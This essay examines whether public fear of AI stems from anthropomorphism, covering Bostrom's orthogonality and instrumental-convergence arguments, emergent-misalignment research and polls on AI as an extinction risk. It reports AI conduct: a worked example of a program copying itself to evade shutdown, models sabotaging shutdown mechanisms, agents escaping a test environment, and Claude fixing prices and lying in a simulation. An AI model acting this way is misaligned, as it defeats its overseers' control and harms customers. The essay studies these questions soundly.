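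A debunking argument becomes a genetic fallacy when someone treats the origin of a belief as proof that it is false, or dismisses the belief without checking for reliable evidence from another source. "You only believe that because you watched *The Terminator*" is an example of this fallacy if the person has other reasons for the belief.

The first step is weaker than critics usually admit, given the mixed results on agency detection and AI's low rank in Friedman's survey. It may also be true of only some people. Someone who got the idea from films may have no better reason for it, but that doesn't show that a researcher who got it from decision theory also lacks one.

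The critics' views can be debunked in the same way. People who build AI for a living, or who enjoy using it every day, have motives to think it safe whether or not it is. Neither side can show that it is right by describing the other's psychology, so the dispute depends on the fourth step.

### The argument without malice

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out an argument for AI risk that doesn't depend on malicious machines, in a form that people still use. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, began the paper by warning against anthropomorphism. Even an alien might care about food, injury or its offspring, because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

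Bostrom's first claim is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and "intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could therefore plan better than any human and have no aim except to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom does not claim that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in the physical world as well as in theory.

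One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and then do it. Bostrom replies that even if moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to understand them.

Pinker accepts something very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He and Bostrom disagree about what follows from it.

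One step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give a capable system the same intermediate aims. Bostrom credits the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives" unless somebody counteracted them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People with all sorts of aims fill in tax returns without any urge to do so, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly all those aims. Bostrom's list of intermediate aims for an advanced AI includes staying in operation, keeping its final goals unchanged, improving its own reasoning and gaining resources.

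Calculating pi is one of Bostrom's harmless goals, and some invented numbers show how it could lead to trouble. Imagine a program whose only goal is to produce as many digits of pi as possible. It produces a million an hour, and its operators will switch it off in ten hours. If it simply keeps calculating, it will produce 10 million digits. Alternatively, it could spend one of the ten hours copying itself to a computer the operators don't know about, where the copy would run for a year, or 8,760 hours. Suppose that the attempt has only a 1% chance of success. Then:

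expected digits = 9 million + (0.01 × 8,760 million) = 96.6 million

That is nearly ten times as many digits as the program would get by accepting the shutdown. Copying itself is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 8,760. The calculation involves no fear of death or dislike of the operators, who affect it only because they are about to cut off the supply of digits. Bostrom extends this reasoning to argue that such a system would often have reason to gather resources without limit and remove possible threats, and that humans could be both a threat and a source of useful matter.

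The example works only if the program has information about the shutdown and a way to avoid it, chooses by comparing long-run results, and has nothing in its goal that counts against escaping. If its goal were to produce digits only until the planned shutdown, a copy running for the following year would not advance that goal. But such limits are harder to write than they look. Bostrom notes that an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources so that it could repeatedly check its count.

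So there is an independent argument for AI risk that has no premise about malice. The fourth step of the debunking argument is true only if this independent argument is bad.

### How the critics answer

Pinker knows the argument and calls its scenarios "self-refuting". He says they require both engineers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire human brains but misunderstands a simple request. He argues that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't accidentally leave them out of an intelligent machine.

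The complaint about misunderstanding doesn't apply to the pi program. It could correctly predict that its operators would object to the copy and still give their objection no weight. Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation allows for this, because knowing what somebody wants is different from wanting it too.

The complaint about engineers is harder to dismiss. Pinker points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their twentieth-century peaks, as governments and engineers learned from their failures. Hanson's Quillette essay adds that companies test their AI systems in great detail because they bear the consequences of mistakes. It compares the worst failures to military coups or to managers stealing from a firm's owners, which usually leave the rest of the world unharmed.

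Learning from accidents works well when people survive them. If Bostrom is right, testing could also miss the danger. The pi program would cooperate while cooperation produced more digits and stop once it could produce more by other means, which might happen only after it had passed every test. Hanson concedes that AI systems might behave deceptively when they can get away with it, but replies that humans do the same, which is why employers monitor them. Whether monitoring can keep up with more capable systems depends on engineering and institutions, and a person can doubt that it will without believing that any machine is malicious.

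Boudry's answer is better because he denies one of the conditions the example needs. The pi program is a single agent with one lasting goal, and Boudry thinks people assume future AI will be like this because they are like this themselves. A language model does nothing until somebody sends it a prompt. Boudry also points out, following the engineer Eric Drexler, that many products now combine dozens of specialised models that start up for a task and then stop. Parts that don't pursue a goal for long have no reason to avoid being switched off.

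Developers have good commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals over long periods, since an agent that can work unsupervised for a week is worth more than one that needs a new prompt every few minutes. Readers who commented on Boudry's essay noted that the tasks agents can do unsupervised were quickly getting longer, and cited a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Boudry's objection may describe the products of a few years ago better than new ones.

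Boudry's evolutionary argument gives a reason to doubt that AI will be selfish, but AI could be dangerous without being selfish. The pi program isn't selfish, and its danger doesn't depend on whether it gains from the result. A guided missile gains nothing by hitting an aircraft, but the pilot still has to avoid it. Boudry partly agrees, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents because a virus can also kill people without wanting to.

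Tests on real systems are hard to interpret. In one set of experiments, AI models sabotaged the mechanism for shutting them down, sometimes even when their instructions told them to allow shutdown, and the researchers discussed this as self-preservation. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on standards of evidence in this kind of research, reports that a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. This counts against the idea that the models feared being switched off, but less against Bostrom's prediction that systems would resist shutdown in order to finish their tasks. The ambiguity matters more for his argument than the incentive does, because a model that doesn't realise a shutdown takes priority has only misread its instructions.

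### Misplaced trust

Anthropomorphism can also make people feel safer than they should. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, made this point in 2008. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky describes old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed the alien would too, without considering why a giant insect would be attracted to a human.

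Anthropomorphism can make a machine seem malicious, but it can also make one seem kind. People expect some common sense and goodwill from each other, and they may expect both from a machine without noticing. Pinker mocks a scenario in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. A human engineer wouldn't need to be told to spare the town, so anyone who imagines one in the machine's place will find the scenario silly and be reassured. Bostrom similarly warns against assuming that a superintelligence would be benevolent and humble because the wise people we know of often are.

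Some of the critics' comfort may come from imagining AI as a familiar kind of animal. Quillette's 2017 essay suggests that people will make AI to serve them, as they bred dogs to, and that it could have the temperament of a panda. But dogs were bred from social mammals that already had much of the capacity for attachment, and AI systems have no such ancestry.

Anthropomorphism can lead people to imagine well-meaning machines as well as malicious ones. This is a problem for the argument that dismisses concern about AI as anthropomorphism, because it assumes the bias makes people more afraid. Someone who stopped anthropomorphising would no longer expect malice or kindness from AI, and might end up more worried than before.

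### Machines that learn from people

In 2008 and 2012 these arguments were about machines that nobody had built. Bostrom expected an AI with a simple goal, like calculating pi, to be easier to create than one with human-like values, but language models have turned out rather differently.

To make an AI assistant, a developer first trains a neural network to predict the next words in a huge collection of mostly human-written text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the next line of a story requires some representation of what its characters believe and want, so the network learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and the AIs in films. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. All three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude.

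On this account, it is reasonable to attribute human motives to the character, as readers do when they discuss what Hamlet wants, but not to the network. Marks and colleagues give examples that are hard to explain otherwise. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged that goal, which the model had apparently picked up from people writing about the dangers of AI.

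If language models acquire something like human motives by learning from human writing, the second step of the debunking argument no longer holds for them. That step was that people would expect human motives in a machine whether or not it had them. For language models the expectation may be accurate, even in people who hold it for bad reasons. Pinker thought evolution had put ambition and resentment only into certain primates, but both also appear throughout the human writing that language models learn from.

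The same training also supplies kindness and common sense, which somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's warning as well. Language models usually do understand that a town matters more than a water level. Marks and colleagues see a reason for optimism, since dangerous behaviour that comes from familiar traits such as paranoia should be easier to look for than the workings of an alien mind. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, and whether the network has some agency of its own.

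### Emergent misalignment

A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues provides striking evidence that models learn whole characters. They further trained GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

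*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a second version of the experiment, in which Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. With that change to the training data, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code was equally bad in both versions, but a teacher has an innocent reason to write it, while a programmer who gives it to an unsuspecting customer probably doesn't. The model seems to have learned to act like the sort of person who would give such an answer.

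Vetter and colleagues reproduced the effect in four smaller models by training them on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another language model grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. When they trained the same models on good answers from the same fields, the highest rate was 0.42%, or one answer out of 240.

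OpenAI researchers learned more about the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in several fields. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers then split the model's internal activity into separate features and compared them before and after the training. The feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour had become more active. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and turning it down in the corrupted models suppressed the misbehaviour.

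In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for producing wrong answers itself, without showing it any bad answers to copy. It too became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

### Only imitation?

A sceptic can accept all of this and say that the models are playing a role, because they have processed many stories about villains and the training has cued them to imitate one. Boudry would call the result an appearance of malice, with no interests behind it. The research supports much of that description. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

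Imitation isn't a complete explanation, though. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on those human-written documents about villains, the effect did not reliably appear, but it did when a language model had rewritten the same content as questions and answers. The format or the machine-written phrasing apparently contributed to the effect, but nobody has yet determined how.

Other sceptics doubt the measurements. Gupta and colleagues graded one set of answers in several ways, varying the judge and the treatment of borderline scores, and found misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a Llama model on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular aesthetic preferences produced misalignment in 5.9% of its coherent answers, and training on scatological subjects did so in 4.5%. Part of the effect may therefore occur because unusual training of any kind weakens a model's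 safety habits. This probably does not explain the whole effect, because a closely related Llama model in Vetter and colleagues' experiments reached 23% to 27%, although differences in grading make the comparison rough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single rate can hide large differences in behaviour, and that a model that has only lost some knowledge may appear to have changed character.

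An AI agent with access to a bank account can do damage even if it is only playing a villain, and Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, given the task of maximising a business's profits, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. This could have been imitation of ruthless managers or a calculation like the pi program's, but customers would pay the same inflated prices either way.

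The distinction matters more to developers because it affects how they could correct the problem. A system that valued only digits of pi would have a reason to resist any change to its goal. A character might be easy to replace, and emergent misalignment at first seemed to be. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it from a corrupted GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a similarly rapid recovery in another model largely vanished once they controlled for the good answers being longer than the bad ones. Developers also can't rely on asking the model whether it is aligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained versions of a model on six kinds of harmful material, and some gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

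## Do worried people fear the machine or the people using it?

In the United States, more people worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters asked 1,202 adults on 24–27 September which concerned them more. Just over half (52%) chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and most of the others had no opinion. The 19-point gap is much too large to be due to sampling chance. If people feared AI because they imagined a hostile mind inside it, we would expect the opposite result.

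A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September found the same order. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Since a majority held each worry, some respondents must have held both.

Quinnipiac made people choose one answer, which hides this overlap. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 48% gave an answer other than human misuse, so at least a quarter of the sample must have been concerned about human survival but more worried about misuse.

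Only a third of Quinnipiac's respondents chose autonomous agents, although the timing should have made people more afraid of machines. News of AI agents escaping from a test was still fresh, and in September a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

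### A human enemy

These polls count against the claim that fear of AI is mostly fear of malicious machines. Even the 33% may overstate that fear, because the question also covered autonomous agents that mean no harm, such as Bostrom's pi program.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true, in which bias makes people much more afraid of machines than they should be, but still less afraid of machines than of criminals. If an unbiased public would have split 80% to 5%, for example, 33% would indicate a large bias. Nobody knows what the unbiased split would be, because it depends on how dangerous autonomous AI is, which is disputed. People also have a good reason to put misuse first, since criminals are already using AI.

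Misuse also involves a malicious agent, though a human one, so the polls fit the broader idea that people overreact to enemies of any kind. Ames and Fiske's participants exaggerated the harm done by human wrongdoers, and Gilbert's essay was about human plots. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that a large portion of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans.

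Many people also distrust the companies that make AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, including 45% who had none. When CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May, 78% thought AI companies wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they wanted to replace workers. This suspicion may be unfair, but it isn't anthropomorphism, because the people who run companies do have motives. It also blurs Quinnipiac's distinction, because an autonomous agent could do damage after people at a company took the risk of releasing it without being able to control it.

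A general bias towards enemies can't explain everything people say about AI, though. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) draws on polling of more than 10,000 Americans, two thirds of whom did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were inaccurate information produced by AI, malicious use by bad actors, and too little control and regulation. Only malicious use requires someone to want to do harm. Pew Research Center (2025) also found Americans worried about AI's effect on human abilities such as creativity and forming relationships, which people could lose even if nobody meant them harm.

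### Sixteen worries in order

Surveys that ask about many worries give a fuller picture than those that offer a choice between two. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., ranks the problems by average concern. The table shows nine of them. Its last column is an interpretation, not part of the survey.

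| Rank | Concern | Who or what would do the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | People spreading falsehoods with AI |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | Criminals and marketers |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Governments |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | Employers, without wanting to hurt anyone |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Whoever controls the best AI |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Armies, with machines choosing the targets |
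| 7 | Handing more and more control to AI | Nobody in particular |
| 13 | Superintelligence | The AI itself, or whoever controls it |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | People, with AI as the victim |

The top three concerns all involve people deliberately using AI against others, while job losses, which don't require anyone to intend harm, came fourth. A general bias towards worrying about enemies would predict this, but the top three also already happen, so we can't tell from the ranking how much of the concern is due to malice and how much to familiarity.

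Superintelligence, the worry closest to a hostile machine, ranked 13th, below people secretly using AI to write their school assignments. The ranking is imprecise because the margins of error of many neighbouring items overlapped, though the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom 12. Concern about superintelligence still averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the rest. The average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. So a person who fears superintelligence probably also dislikes AI plagiarism, which points to a general attitude towards AI more than a specific fear of artificial minds. Some of the correlation may only reflect people's habit of giving high or low answers across all the questions.

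Clearer Thinking also tested whether vivid descriptions make people more afraid. Half the participants saw one-sentence definitions, while the rest also read longer texts with examples. The text on superintelligence described a machine that takes over the planet's resources because its inventor told it to make as much money as possible, and mentioned the end of all life on earth. The longer texts raised the average across the 16 concerns by only 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. This result gives no evidence that reading a frightening story about AI makes people panic, although an average across 16 concerns could hide an effect on one of them.

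Campaigners have reached a similar ranking by asking what would make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction got a modest response, and those about existential risk came last.

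People may fear a risk even when a message about it doesn't persuade them. Trippenbach and colleagues also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. In various polls, a similar share, around 60%, are concerned about losing control of AI. People may see more point in signing a petition about jobs than one about extinction. The wording of the messages also matters. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the results for the whole mental health theme, and three messages are a small sample of those that could be written about existential risk.

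Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. If that is right, these tendencies make people worry too little about an AI catastrophe. But the test didn't measure any of them, and the researchers want to mobilise the public, so they already believe the danger is real.

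### Do people expect a smarter machine to be worse?

If people fear AI because they assume, as Pinker argues, that intelligence comes with a desire to dominate, they should also expect a more intelligent machine to be more ruthless. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) found the reverse in nine studies with nearly 4,000 participants.

In one study, British participants read about either a man named Tom or an AI named OmegaAI. The character began with very low intelligence, then became intelligent "at a super-human level" after a scientific breakthrough. Participants rated the character's morality before and after the change on a seven-point scale. Tom's rating rose by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1, although only the character's intelligence had changed.

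People might reasonably expect a smarter machine to understand moral rules better, so Myers and Everett tested whether people also expected it to care about them. They defined intelligence for new participants as only the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, then asked separately about moral understanding and about motivation, such as a concern for avoiding harm and a wish to help others. Both ratings rose with intelligence. The increase in motivation was again larger for the AI than for the man, and participants trusted the smarter AI more but did not trust the smarter man more.

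These participants treat intelligence as a sign of goodness, so they evidently don't accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If this is a mistake, it is the opposite of the one Pinker describes. Myers and Everett worry that this belief could lead people to trust powerful systems too much. They note that more capable models currently tend to match human moral judgements better, but they attribute this mostly to developers' safety training rather than to intelligence.

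One weakness of the breakthrough experiment is that a very unintelligent program may get a low moral rating because it has no morals at all, not because people think it is immoral. Some of the improvement in OmegaAI's rating could therefore reflect a change from having no morals to having some. Other versions of the experiment, which compared separate groups who read about a high- or low-intelligence AI, have the same problem.

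Greater trust did not make people feel safe either. A more intelligent AI seemed no more or less dangerous in some of the studies, slightly less dangerous in one, and more dangerous in the last. Participants in that last study expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous, as people might think of a well-trained guard dog. Those who expected a bigger improvement in the AI's or the man's motivation tended to expect less danger, while expecting a bigger improvement in moral understanding made no clear difference. So people's fears seem to depend partly on the intentions they imagine, though they mostly imagine that a clever machine has good ones.

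### Minds and threats

The evidence on whether seeing a mind in AI makes people afraid of it is thin, and part of it is only correlational. People do attribute some mind to machines, though not much. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a review of this research, describes one set of ratings in which participants credited every machine, including humanoid robots, with less agency than a frog. Surveys such as *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) ask Americans how much mind they see in AI, but a correlation between those answers and fear would not show which causes the other, because frightened people may be quicker to see a mind.

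Experiments can settle which is cause and which is effect. For *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) invented an office assistant called Corion that did calculations and looked up information. In their first experiment, 254 Americans read either that Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, or that it could do neither. In the second, 256 others read either that Corion had feelings and moods or that it had none. Everyone then rated Corion's mind from 0 to 100 and rated how harmful robots and AIs in general might be on a seven-point scale.

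Both descriptions made people see much more mind in the AI but expect only slightly more harm from it. Describing it as autonomous raised the mind rating by about 28 points and describing it as having feelings raised it by about 45, but each raised expected harm by only about half a point out of seven. Two larger experiments combined the descriptions. Across all four experiments, autonomy increased the sense of threat more than feelings did, and the effect of feelings was inconsistent.

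That difference matters for the bias claim. Feelings would make a machine more like a person, but they wouldn't by themselves make it harder to control. A machine that can restart itself and choose new goals is harder to control, so people who find it more threatening may be judging it sensibly. Autonomy and feelings are hard to separate, however, because participants who read only about Corion's autonomy also rated it higher on feelings.

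Everyone also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. A machine with feelings would have reason to resent this, so the story might have produced more fear than a neutral one.

Pauketat and colleagues also review research which found that an AI with both thoughts and emotions scares people more than one with only thoughts or emotions. But human-like qualities can also increase trust. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), which looks at chatbots in risky settings such as financial investing, leaves open in its hypothesis whether a more human-seeming chatbot would make people see more risk or less. Losing money on a chatbot's advice is also a very different danger from losing control of AI.

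### Frankenstein and the films

Isaac Asimov called the fear of artificial beings the "Frankenstein complex" in his science fiction about robots. The name comes from Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which Victor Frankenstein creates an intelligent being, abandons it in horror, and dies at the end of the feud that follows. Ordinary people in Asimov's stories fear that robots will replace or dominate them, even though built-in laws forbid the robots to harm humans.

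Fear of replacement is common in surveys. In the May CBS News poll, 65% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. There is less support for the idea that making an artificial mind is wrong in itself, which is how many people read *Frankenstein*. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. The rest include people with no firm view, so the objection is a minority position or close to one, but it is not rare.

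The word "robot" comes from a play in which the robots rebel. The play and the golem story that Berent cites show that the idea is old, but not that such stories cause today's fears, since the same fears could have produced the stories. Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that the television series *Black Mirror* has influenced public discussion of technology, but this does not show that it made anyone more afraid of AI. An experiment to test whether such stories cause fear would have to randomly assign people to watch either a film about hostile machines or something else, then compare the two groups' fears, preferably weeks later.

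Films could even make people less worried, by making warnings about real AI harder to take seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* help audiences picture a loss of control, but also lead them to group it with superhero villains rather than with serious policy issues.

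## Where does the public rank AI among possible catastrophes?

When pollsters ask about AI alone, many Americans say it threatens humanity, as 73% did in the September Quinnipiac University Poll. When pollsters ask about it alongside other dangers, people usually rank it below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Sometimes the same polling company gets both results. Much of the difference comes from how the question is asked, so this section starts with polls that ask it the same way.

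### Choosing from a list

In August 2025 the polling company YouGov showed 1,128 American adults a list of 11 possible causes of human extinction and asked them to choose up to three they thought most likely. In the results, published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid or meteor. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, almost level with volcanoes and tsunamis (15%). The bees dying out received 11%. Another 3% chose a zombie apocalypse, so a few respondents may not have taken the question seriously.

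People in other Western countries gave similar answers. YouGov ran the survey in nine countries, including the United States. Between 9% and 16% of people in each country chose AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. The American figure for AI was at the top of its range.

AI ranks no higher when people may choose only one danger. In September 2023 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 3,242 Americans to pick the most concerning of five threats to humanity. Nuclear war got 37%, climate change 30%, a pandemic 16% and AI 14%, leaving about 3% for an asteroid. The gap between AI and pandemics is small enough to be due to chance. Five months earlier, in a poll of 2,444 American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), about 4% chose AI, fewer than chose any of the other four extinction threats listed.

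### Rating every danger

People report much more concern about AI when they rate each danger separately. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were that each of nine causes would end the human race. The share who were at least somewhat concerned was 66% for both nuclear weapons and world war, 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change and 46% for AI, which again ranked fifth. An act of God, an asteroid, a global inability to have children and an alien invasion all ranked lower.

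YouGov listed nuclear weapons and world war separately, although many people who fear one are probably also thinking of the other. If YouGov had combined them, AI would have ranked fourth. Any ranking depends partly on how finely the pollster divides the other dangers.

The same respondents also rated how likely each cause was to end humanity, and AI ranked seventh on likelihood, compared with fifth on concern. The share who thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity was 44%, nearly the same as the share who were concerned about it. AI ranked lower on likelihood because more people considered some other causes likely than were concerned about them. For an act of God, for example, the shares were 62% and 42%.

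The public appears to rank AI consistently above asteroids when pollsters ask about concern (in YouGov's ratings and the Chicago Council's single-choice question), but below them when pollsters ask about likelihood (in YouGov's ratings and its 2025 list). People may regard asteroids as proven capable of wiping out a species, since one helped to kill the dinosaurs, but see no reason to worry about one this year.

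### Answering without a list

An estimated 9% of Britons would name AI when asked what is most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids. These estimates come from *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), which surveyed 1,452 British adults and weighted the sample to match the population. Respondents wrote their answers in three empty boxes, so no list reminded them of dangers they might not have thought of. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand.

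The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, got a result close to this when it asked a similar open question. About 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. Open questions like these are the best available measure of salience because they don't mention AI to respondents. When asked how humanity could end, about nine in ten people don't include AI in their first three answers.

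Elsey and Moss compared their results with a 2023 YouGov poll that asked Britons to choose from a list. In that poll, 17% chose AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids all had smaller shares with the list. This is partly because YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each, while about 90% of those who wrote their own answers gave three different kinds. Giving fewer answers should have lowered AI's share too, so its higher share suggests that the list led more people to choose AI by reminding them of it.

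Elsey and Moss offer two possible explanations. AI may not occur to people as a cause of extinction, though they find the idea plausible once they see it. Or it may occur to them, but they don't mention it for fear of looking silly, a fear that disappears when a pollster offers AI as a respectable answer. The two explanations imply different amounts of hidden concern, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

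The table sets the main results side by side. All figures are percentages.

| Poll | Question | Nuclear | Climate | Pandemic | Asteroid | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, August 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes of extinction, from a list | 55 | 34 | 26 | 22 | 16 |
| US, September 2023 | Single most concerning threat to humanity, from a list | 37 | 30 | 16 | About 3 | 14 |
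| US, April 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that it will end humanity | 66 | 52 | 53 | 37 | 46 |
| Britain, summer 2024 | Three likeliest causes of extinction, unprompted | 42 | 58 | 37 | 25 | 9 |

AI's share varies from 9% to 46%, but it ranks below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics in every row. Some sceptics say the public should worry about nuclear war or pandemics before AI, and the public already says it does.

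### How 43% can be concerned when 16% choose AI

In November 2023, YouGov asked 1,989 American adults how concerned they were that AI might cause the end of the human race. The two most concerned groups made up 43% of the sample (18% and 25%). The total was about the same in mid-2025, weeks before the poll in which 16% of Americans put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction.

These numbers are consistent. A woman might rate her concern about nuclear war as 9 out of 10, climate change as 8, a pandemic as 7 and AI as 6. She would count as concerned in a poll that asked only about AI, but a poll that asked for her top three concerns would not record her concern about AI. Even if everyone who chose AI in August was also concerned about it, 27% of Americans, more than 60% of the concerned group, must have been concerned without choosing it.

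Competition from other dangers can't be the whole explanation, however, because many people didn't use all their choices. The shares for all the causes in the August poll add up to 208%, and 10% of respondents answered "don't know". The rest therefore chose about 2.3 causes each on average, so at least a third or so of them had a choice left over. They could have added AI without dropping another cause, but didn't. Some may have been in a hurry, but others presumably found AI worrying but didn't consider it one of the *most* likely causes, which is what they were asked to choose.

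The wording of the rating question tends to raise the level of concern people report. According to a comment on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "how concerned are you about the possibility" can mean two things. Some people will answer based on how likely they think the event is, and others based on how bad it would be. Since nothing is much worse than extinction, the second group can say "very concerned" about something they consider almost impossible.

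Naming a specific cause also seems to create concern. In the April 2023 poll, YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without mentioning any causes, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked the same people about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also worry that the human race will end, so the first number should have been at least as high as the second. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a broader event that includes it. A mushroom cloud is easier to picture than "the end of the human race." The effect inflates concern about any danger a pollster names, so it distorts the level of concern about AI more than AI's rank.

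Small changes of wording seem to affect the results far less than moving from ratings to a limited number of choices. YouGov ran the April 2023 poll to check an earlier one of 20,810 people, which critics had faulted for mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. YouGov moved that passage to later in the questionnaire, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI with eight other causes. Concern stayed at 46%. YouGov also tested three versions of a question about pausing AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with arguments for a pause, and 60% with arguments on both sides.

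Time limits probably matter too. In the same poll, 18% of Americans thought human extinction was at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% thought it was at least somewhat likely within a thousand. Extinction is also an extreme standard. *Topline questionnaire*, from an earlier American survey by the AI policy research centre GovAI, defined a global risk as something that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population. COVID-19 would easily meet that definition, though it came nowhere near ending humanity. A poll about extinction doesn't record whether people expect AI to cause a disaster that most of humanity survives.

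### Which party worries more?

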